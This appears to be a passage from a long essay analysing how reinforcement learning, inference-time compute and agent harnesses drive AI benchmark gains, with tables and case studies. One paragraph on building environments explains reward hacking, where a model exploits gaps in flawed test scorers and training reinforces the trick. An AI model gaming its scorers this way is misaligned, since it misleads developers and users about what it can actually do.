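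His figures come from one company's models on one kind of test, and they describe what happens when compute grows. They don't rule out getting more from the same compute, as ScaleRL did. But both studies clearly show that RL with a fixed recipe has steeply diminishing returns.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a companion essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a reason to expect worse returns on longer tasks. An attempt at a task near the limit of a model's ability may take more than a million tokens, but its pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Ord estimates that RL on such tasks provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

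A pass-or-fail result gives a model little information, but it can still improve the model a lot if the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge. The result concerns exactly the skill the developer wants, whereas much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns how people word things. R1-Zero gained 55 points on the AIME from reinforcement learning that used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining.

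Newer results don't settle how soon the returns run out. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that scores on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, with smooth gains on unseen tasks. Plotted against that logarithm, the scores form a straight line, on which each doubling of steps adds the same number of points and no ceiling is visible. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this conflicts with an S-shaped curve by fitting both shapes to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then extended the training to almost twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Meta's result doesn't show that Muse Spark's gains would continue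 indefinitely, because an S-shaped curve also looks straight near its middle.

### RL's share of training compute

RL took a small share of the compute in early reasoning models. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that training a model to reason typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, when the largest complete training runs exceeded 10²⁶. The share was probably rising quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI increased it by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

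For the frontier models of 2026, public figures give only an upper limit on how much RL compute has grown. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, including RL. If RL began at 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, it could have grown by a factor of at most 100 to 1,000 in these models, even if all their compute had gone to RL. By Ord's rule, in which the RL factor is the square of the equivalent inference factor, that growth would be equivalent to about 10 to 30 times more inference-time compute. This is a large gain, but well short of the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute that Ord says is needed to raise a score from 20% to 80%.

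*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, says that Cursor, which makes a code editor, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. It concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier laboratories in general. One company's coding model is weak evidence for that, because a laboratory that pretrains a much larger base model would need much more post-training compute to exceed what it used in pretraining.

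RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. By the usual rules, generating a token takes about 2 × N FLOP and learning from it takes 6 × N, so generation should be about a quarter of the arithmetic in an RL run. But in the agent experiments by Wei and colleagues, generation took about 80% of the GPU-hours in GRPO runs. A chip does far less arithmetic per second when it generates text one token at a time than when it trains on finished text. RL could therefore take up half of a developer's chip time but much less than half of the model's training FLOP.

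Lambert (2026) says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete frontier post-training is quickly coming to require more resources than most groups have, as pretraining already did by early 2023.

### Building environments

More RL compute helps only if there are enough good tasks. The terminal tasks that Wei and colleagues used are typical of environments for agents. The model receives a task and controls a sandbox, a computer isolated from the outside world. It types a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, for up to 64 turns. The reward depends only on hidden tests of the computer's final state, so the model can use any method that works.

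The builder of such a task has to prepare the files and software, make sure a solution exists and set a suitable difficulty. The scorer is usually the hardest part, because it should accept every valid solution, including ones the builder never thought of, and reject everything else. Developers buy many environments from outside companies, which accounts for part of their large spending on data.

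Running the environments is expensive too. One GRPO run in the terminal experiments used 342 GPU-hours for about 100,000 attempts. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $680, or less than a cent per attempt. That model had 4 billion parameters. Kimi K3 uses 26 times as many for each token, and an attempt of a million tokens is at least 15 times as long as those in the experiment. At the same efficiency, 100,000 such attempts would cost more than $250,000, before paying for sandboxes, outside services and any models used as judges.

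A flawed scorer wastes some of this money. If a task is impossible because its tests contain a mistake, every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Tasks that have become too easy are just as useless. Khatri and colleagues found that ignoring groups of attempts with identical rewards raised the performance ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

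Flawed scoring can also teach the model the wrong behavior. Suppose again that 2 of 8 answers are correct, but the tests wrongly reject one of them. The rejected answer then has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes a correct solution less likely. If the tests instead accept both correct answers and a third that only exploits a gap in the tests, all three have an advantage of +1.29, and training reinforces the trick as strongly as the correct solutions. Exploiting the scoring in this way is called reward hacking. The model can come to use a trick routinely if it works on many tasks, because training rewards the same trick repeatedly, while each correct solution fits only its own task.

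As models improve, they find gaps in their scorers that earlier models missed, so developers have to keep repairing the scorers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, repeatedly used earlier checkpoints of its new model to strengthen its scorers, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). The problem is worse for tasks without a clear right answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the more the reward depends on the model being trained, as when a model judges its own work, the more the measured gains depend on quirks of the scorer.

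### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. This has led to a long dispute over whether RL adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k with a large k measures the range of problems it can solve at all. RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models overtook them at large k, across several model families and RL methods, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The paper concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve, but found that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning.

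A made-up test with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time but the second only 0.1% of the time. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 64 attempts, both models almost always solve the first problem, but the base model solves the second 73% of the time, compared with 6% for the RL-trained model. Average pass@64 therefore falls from 86% to 53%.

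Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued the opposite in *ProRL*, also from 2025. They thought earlier studies had stopped training too soon, and trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues put the compute at 16,000 GPU-hours. The trained model found solution strategies the base model had not shown. Its range grew on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but levelled off on others.

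Later studies found both effects, sometimes in the same model. Cheng and colleagues let models make up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In mathematics, RL usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics problems raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test. The result depends on the base model, the training problems and the test, so no single experiment can settle the question for RL in general.

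Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems while making it lose the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training, with up to 256 attempts at each, and found that the losses offset more of the gains as training went on. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while training on easier ones could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training on problems in a well-chosen order can take a model past its original limits.

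The effect of RL also depends on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on solutions greatly raised pass@32, and RL afterwards slightly lowered it. When the researchers applied RL directly to the same pretraining checkpoint, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Fine-tuning may have left less to discover through RL.

The number of attempts can change the conclusion too. Meta takes the rise in Muse Spark's pass@16 as a sign that RL didn't reduce the variety of its reasoning. But *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an RL run on a 14-billion-parameter model in which pass@16 rose by nearly 5 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, so sixteen attempts may be too few to detect a loss. With a very large number of attempts, lucky guesses can raise the score. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of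 the time.

To get around this, Cheng and colleagues compared a model's methods as well as its answers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions both before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of items in all 16 answers, while after RL it used a much faster binary search in 11 of 16.

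That doesn't prove the method was new. If the base model used binary search 2% of the time, 16 samples would miss it 72% of the time. Strictly speaking, nothing a model writes after RL can be new in this sense, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. But in practice, the base model can't find a solution it would write only once in a trillion attempts.

On long tasks, making each step more reliable can also let a model do jobs that it couldn't do before. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and RL raises the success rate of each step from 90% to 99%. The base model would complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and the RL-trained model would complete it 37% of the time. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real agents can recover from some mistakes. Still, it helps explain how RL could add little to the range of short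 problems a model can solve and yet greatly improve its work as an agent.

Most of the evidence thus suggests that RL mainly redistributes probability among things the base model could already do, though it also extends the model's abilities somewhat on problems the base model rarely solved. These experiments used far smaller models and much less RL than frontier training does, so frontier models may have gained more new abilities than these results suggest. Any narrowing of the range of problems a model can solve is still a drawback. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that the problems at risk, those a model solves only occasionally, are the ones for which making several attempts helps most.

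### SWE-2, a case with a known base

Outsiders rarely know whether two frontier models share a base. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this. If it is right, a comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is mostly a test of post-training. The base is known for SWE-2, a coding model that Cognition released in September 2026. Cognition started from Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained heavily with RL for coding, and continued with its own RL.

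| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

The extra training raised the FrontierCode score from 44.2% to 50.0%, and scores on the other three benchmarks by 4.5 to 5.8 points. FrontierCode has only 100 tasks, so its gain equals about six more tasks, but similar gains on all four benchmarks make chance an unlikely explanation. Both models share K3's pretraining, architecture and original post-training, so the improvement must have come from what Cognition did afterwards, except for any part due to differences in how the two models were run in the tests.

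The comparison can't show which part of Cognition's work was responsible. The company tripled its number of RL environments, strengthened the scorers and added tasks that test whether the model follows instructions. It also changed the reward to

R = S − λ × C

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt and λ is a penalty that depends on how much effort the user has asked for. With a penalty of 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt that cost $2 would earn 0.8, and a failed one would earn −0.2. This teaches the model to spend more only when it improves the chance of success enough to be worth it. Cognition's announcement doesn't break down the gain by ingredient. Separating them would take several more training runs on K3, each leaving out one change.

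The 5.8 points also reflect only a second round of RL. K3 had already made the easier gains in Moonshot's training, so RL's total contribution to SWE-2 is probably much larger. All four benchmarks, including Cognition's own FrontierCode, test programming or work in a terminal, so the gains may not extend to other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models' scores in some other fields fell.

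Between SWE-1.7 and SWE-2, Cognition's score on Terminal-Bench 4 rose from 7.6% to 27.3%. Most of that gain came with the new starting model, K3, which scored 21.5% before Cognition trained it. K3 had nearly three times as many parameters as the model behind SWE-1.7 and had already been through Moonshot's RL. Cognition's RL closed only about a sixth of the gap between K3 and Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8%. On FrontierCode, it closed most of the gap, and SWE-2 nearly matched Fable 5.1.

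## More computation at answer time, and the software around the model

Cognition offers SWE-2 at several effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it finishes. On FrontierCode, Cognition reports an average of 53 steps per task at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at max. The model's parameters are the same at every setting, so any difference in score comes from inference-time compute. When developers announce a new model, they usually report scores from a high setting, using a harness (the software around the model) that they chose.

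### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer. A model does a nearly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, however hard the problem is. But each token it writes becomes input for the next ones, so a long answer lets it work through a problem in thousands of small steps, check results and go back after a mistake. Reinforcement learning teaches models to do this productively.

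A developer can also run the model several times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. This formula applies to one problem at a time, so using it on a benchmark average can mislead. If a model scores 20% because it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, it will still solve only 20% of them with ten attempts at each.

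The 89% is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten answers is right. A computer can check a formal proof, or a program that has good tests. For other problems, one option is to take the most common answer. This works if the right answer comes up 20% of the time and no wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. But if 30% of the attempts make the same mistake, more attempts make that mistake more likely to win the vote.

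Another option is to have a second model judge the answers. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are correct, it accepts 19 of those and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so about 70% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 20% of all attempts. More attempts can't raise that 70%, because the judge's error rates stay the same.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much recognizing a correct answer matters. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and let each model submit repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields, the extra answers added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Even the 9.3-point gain relied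 on lenient scoring, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. On HealthBench, a medical test, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's judging either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on 200 proofs matched the reference grades 84% of the time, whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof or 10,400. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at its highest setting.

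A developer can use a fixed token budget for one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget across ten attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and splitting helped only once the total budget reached around 9 million tokens. The newest models gained least, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

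In a team of agents, one model divides a job and passes parts of it to other models or copies of itself. Each agent starts with a short, relevant text instead of the full history, and several can work at once. But agents can duplicate each other's work or lose information when they pass it on. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an agent that only searches the code raised scores on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2.1 to 2.2 points across several models.

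More elaborate setups don't always help. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes a competition entry that could generate several candidate actions and use an arbiter to choose between them. The entry's best run used neither feature. In 2025, most teams of agents relied on elaborate prompts, and an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page predicted that developers would train agents to work together instead. If they do, some of the benefit of the harness will come from the model itself.

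### How scores rise with compute

Test scores usually rise in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, until the curve flattens. In the o1 chart that Ord analysed, each tenfold increase in inference-time compute added about 30 points to the AIME score. The ten-thousandth reasoning step adds far less to the score than the tenth, though it takes about the same compute.

The slope depends heavily on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators normally allow with much larger ones, using six models ranging from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget makes the benchmarks comparable.

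| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

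Terminal-Bench scores rose little because the budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because the test included only 12 problems. HealthBench scores hardly change with longer runs. A model that doesn't know a drug interaction may not be able to work it out by thinking longer, although HealthBench's grading could also be responsible.

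More training and more inference can partly replace each other. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and compared the best performers in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA, models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). In every period he examined, the gains from using more tokens shrank as token use grew, so a weak model can't keep closing the gap by reasoning for longer.

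Most users control how much computation a model uses at answer time through effort settings, which developers build in during training. Moonshot trained a separate version of Kimi K3 for each combination of subject and effort level and then distilled them into one model, while Cognition trained all of SWE-2's levels in a single run. A higher setting usually raises both the score and the cost, but not always. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six settings, each run in two harnesses, on unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover.

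| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, OpenAI's context features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard harness, maximum effort gave the highest score and cost the least. Astra probably wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one, which saved more than the extra reasoning cost. An effort setting is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a model used.

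More effort can also lower a score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 did worse at max effort on two coding tests. A developer of FrontierCode said he expected such a drop on his test because it also grades whether a model changes only what it needs to, and Opus 5 tends to rewrite surrounding code at high effort.

### Ord's division of the gain

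If longer answers raise scores this much, a new model's gain may come mainly from using more tokens. Ord tried to measure how much of the gain does in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, and assumed that both had the same base model.

Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at several reasoning budgets against the logarithm of the tokens it used, and drew a line through them. He extended the line to Sonnet 3.5's token count. The gap at that point between the line and Sonnet 3.5's score is the gain from RL at equal answer length. The rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from longer answers.

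| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Answers to the MATH problems were up to 30 times as long as Sonnet 3.5's. Ord thinks the split matters because users pay for the tokens in every answer, while a developer pays for training only once.

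Ord took his data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which had credited about half the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. Epoch AI attributed to RL all of Sonnet 3.7's gain over Sonnet 3.5 with extended reasoning turned off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5, a difference that Ord's line corrects for. The two splits also use different units, since Epoch AI measured gains by how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same score.

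Ord points out that if Anthropic also improved the base model between the two releases, the true effect of RL at equal length would be even smaller. The bigger weakness is that he compares only one pair of models, both now old, on three tests of mathematics and science.

### Does RL deserve credit for the longer answers?

One reply is that Sonnet 3.5 could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Ord agrees that RL made the long answers useful, and he says in his follow-up essay that this may be RL's most important legacy. His shares describe what users have to pay for but don't show what would have happened without RL.

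To find that out, someone would have to give Sonnet 3.5 the larger token budget, and no public data exist for that test. If it gained 5 points on MATH, then 6 points of the 34-point improvement would come from RL alone, 5 from the larger budget alone, and 23 only from having both. It would be arbitrary to credit those 23 points to either inference or RL.

Results from later models suggest that training determines how much reasoning a model can use. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on FrontierMath levelled off at smaller budgets for Opus 4 and GPT-5 than for their successors. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models' scores peaked at higher token counts on most of his tests. RL is a likely cause, though the newer models differ in many other ways.

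SWE-2 is a cleaner test because its starting model, Kimi K3, is known. Cognition reports that RL with a cost penalty raised Kimi K3's scores across the whole range of costs, so RL can improve a model without relying mainly on longer answers. How much of the gain comes from longer answers depends partly on whether the developer penalizes token use during training.

### Old scores with fewer tokens

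The other main reply to Ord is that newer models often need fewer tokens to match an old score. Ord himself reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on GPQA and a programming test. If a tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, GPT-5 would score about 14 points higher than o3 when both use the same number of tokens. That is a larger gain than the 4 to 9 points he found for Sonnet 3.7, but it includes the effect of every difference between o3 and GPT-5, not only RL.

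Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a more extreme example. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell by only about a factor of 3 in eight months. Over longer periods, Epoch AI and *The Price of Progress* (2025) both estimate that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. An Epoch AI headline in September 2026 said that AI prices were falling by a factor of 13 a year. Only part of the fall comes from better models, because cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also lower prices.

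McFadyen and colleagues compared how many tokens each model used on the tasks it could solve. Newer models used fewer on four of six benchmarks but showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. This result is weaker than Epoch AI's example, perhaps because newer models also solve harder problems, which take more tokens. The results were similar when the comparison was restricted to tasks that every model solved. Newer models improved more in other ways: they solved tasks the older ones never did and succeeded more consistently.

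Using fewer tokens does not always save compute, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. According to Anthropic's guidance, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, Fable 5 at low or medium effort often beats earlier models at extra high effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 had the top score on FrontierCode even at medium effort. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, running a set of ten evaluations cost nearly $10,000 with Fable 5 and just under $5,000 with Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about 5.7% higher.

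Longer tasks also need more tokens simply because they contain more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes dividing the model's cost by what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an old model does a one-hour job for $2, and a person charges $60. If a new model does an eight-hour job for $16, and the person charges $480, token spending has risen eightfold but the ratio is still one to thirty. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts use invented data, so the idea still needs to be tested on real data.

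Ord's shares are probably about right for mathematics in the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models. They don't apply to later releases, where gains at equal token counts are much larger. A new model's best published score may still reflect both a better model and a bigger token budget.

### The same model in different harnesses

A harness gives a model tools and instructions, controls what stays in view when the text gets too long, and determines when the model stops. These functions can greatly affect a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at max effort scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. At low effort, the difference was 80 points.

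In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The harness with OpenAI's features also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, so the model didn't have to work out the same things again. On games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features.

The model still mattered more than the harness. According to R&D World, the best frontier model when ARC Prize launched the test, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. If that run used a similar standard harness, moving from Opus 4.6 to Astra added about 62 points, and changing the harness added at most another 37.

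The harness can easily decide how models of similar strength rank. On SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 to Anthropic's Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a small version of another programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness made for software work and 34% in a general one. More software isn't always better, though. The web company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

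Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable frontier models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) seems to contradict them. It estimated a separate effect for each model and each harness, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The best and worst models differed by 0.451 in score, 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

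The two results are closer than they look, because a difference of 0.087 is about 9 points out of 100, nearly the same as Opus 4.5's gain from Claude Code. The models in the Harbor study probably differed from one another much more than the six leading models on SWE-bench Pro did. Harbor's estimate also averages each harness over many models and tests, which hides cases where a harness suits one model especially well.

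Stronger models may depend less on their harness, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. With a lenient pass mark, stronger models' performance varied less between harnesses (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73). When only full marks counted as a pass, the pattern disappeared (+0.16).

How much the ranking of models changes with the harness also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) scored how consistent the ranking is across harnesses, with 1 meaning that it does not change. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on a test of web browsing. The web-browsing score is very uncertain, with an interval from nearly 0 to 0.58.

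### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An evaluator comparing two models should use the same tasks, scorer, tools and harness for both. Zhang and colleagues recommend either one disclosed harness for every model or a grid in which every model runs in every harness. A single harness requires fewer runs but may suit one model better than the other. A grid shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. Someone who is only choosing which product to buy can instead compare each model in its developer's own harness, as long as they don't credit the whole difference to the model.

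For scores to be comparable, the tests must also match in how many attempts the model gets, whether it is told when an answer is wrong, and who picks the final answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback alone changed the gain from repeated answers by 16 points, more than many new models add to the score.

Running two models at effort settings with the same name isn't enough for a fair comparison. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, offers only high and max, and that Kimi K3's reasoning can't be turned off. The meaning of "high" also depends on how each developer trained its model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over the same wide range of budgets and comparing the whole performance curves. One model is clearly better if its curve is higher at every budget, but if the curves cross, the better model depends on the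 budget.

Models can be compared on equal budgets of tokens, FLOP or dollars. Equal token counts favour larger models. Comparing at equal FLOP would be fairer, but outsiders rarely know the number of active parameters. Equal cost is a practical measure, though prices also reflect profit margins and differences in hardware. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one such cost comparison from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On its index of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for about the same cost, and matched Claude Fable 5 for less than half the cost per task.

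Small tests also need repeated runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But random variation between runs could move a score by 0.133, or two tasks, so some of the smaller differences may have been due to chance.

Few public comparisons meet these conditions, partly because they are expensive. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* covered only four benchmarks and skipped the max setting on the proprietary models because of its price, but still used about $14,000 worth of computation. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across effort settings. A rise in the index can therefore reflect a larger inference budget as well as a better model.

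## What the labs' own loss curves show

Pretraining loss isolates the base model, which a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index does not, but the leading developers rarely share their figures. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's. They were debating how to slow AI development. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks for this purpose. The figures are still the best public evidence of how much the base models behind each release have improved.

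### The two sets of measurements

OpenAI scored its base models on a fixed sample of its internal source code, which it keeps out of their training data. *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying they use this code because they know it isn't publicly available, so a model can't do well by having memorised it. They also joked that a model is its loss on the company's code.

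The last column below gives AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, which Kaplan reports for both companies' models.

| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
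| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means that it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, compared with 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic also measured loss on its own code. Its chart covers models from Claude 1 through three that it has kept internal, and the model with the lowest loss is the strongest one it uses in-house.

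| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
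| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Claude 1 has a much lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, though it is a far weaker model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the two companies used different text and different units. Only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared. The difference in units alone could account for the whole gap. If a token of code averages three bytes, a loss of 0.9 per token is the same as 0.3 per byte. The choice of text also affects the loss, because routine code full of repeated patterns is easier to predict than an unusual research program.

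AECI scores are easier to compare between companies, but the comparison is still imperfect. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which probably favours Claude a little.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The next model, o3, scores another 6.5 points higher, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Nearly all of this 22-point gain must have come from something that loss on code doesn't measure. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning and the longer answers it made useful.

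The equal losses also support SemiAnalysis's statement that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, although two different bases could have the same loss by coincidence. OpenAI might have continued pretraining on, say, chemistry papers, which would have improved the base without making it much better at predicting source code. A small part of the 22 points may therefore come from pretraining.

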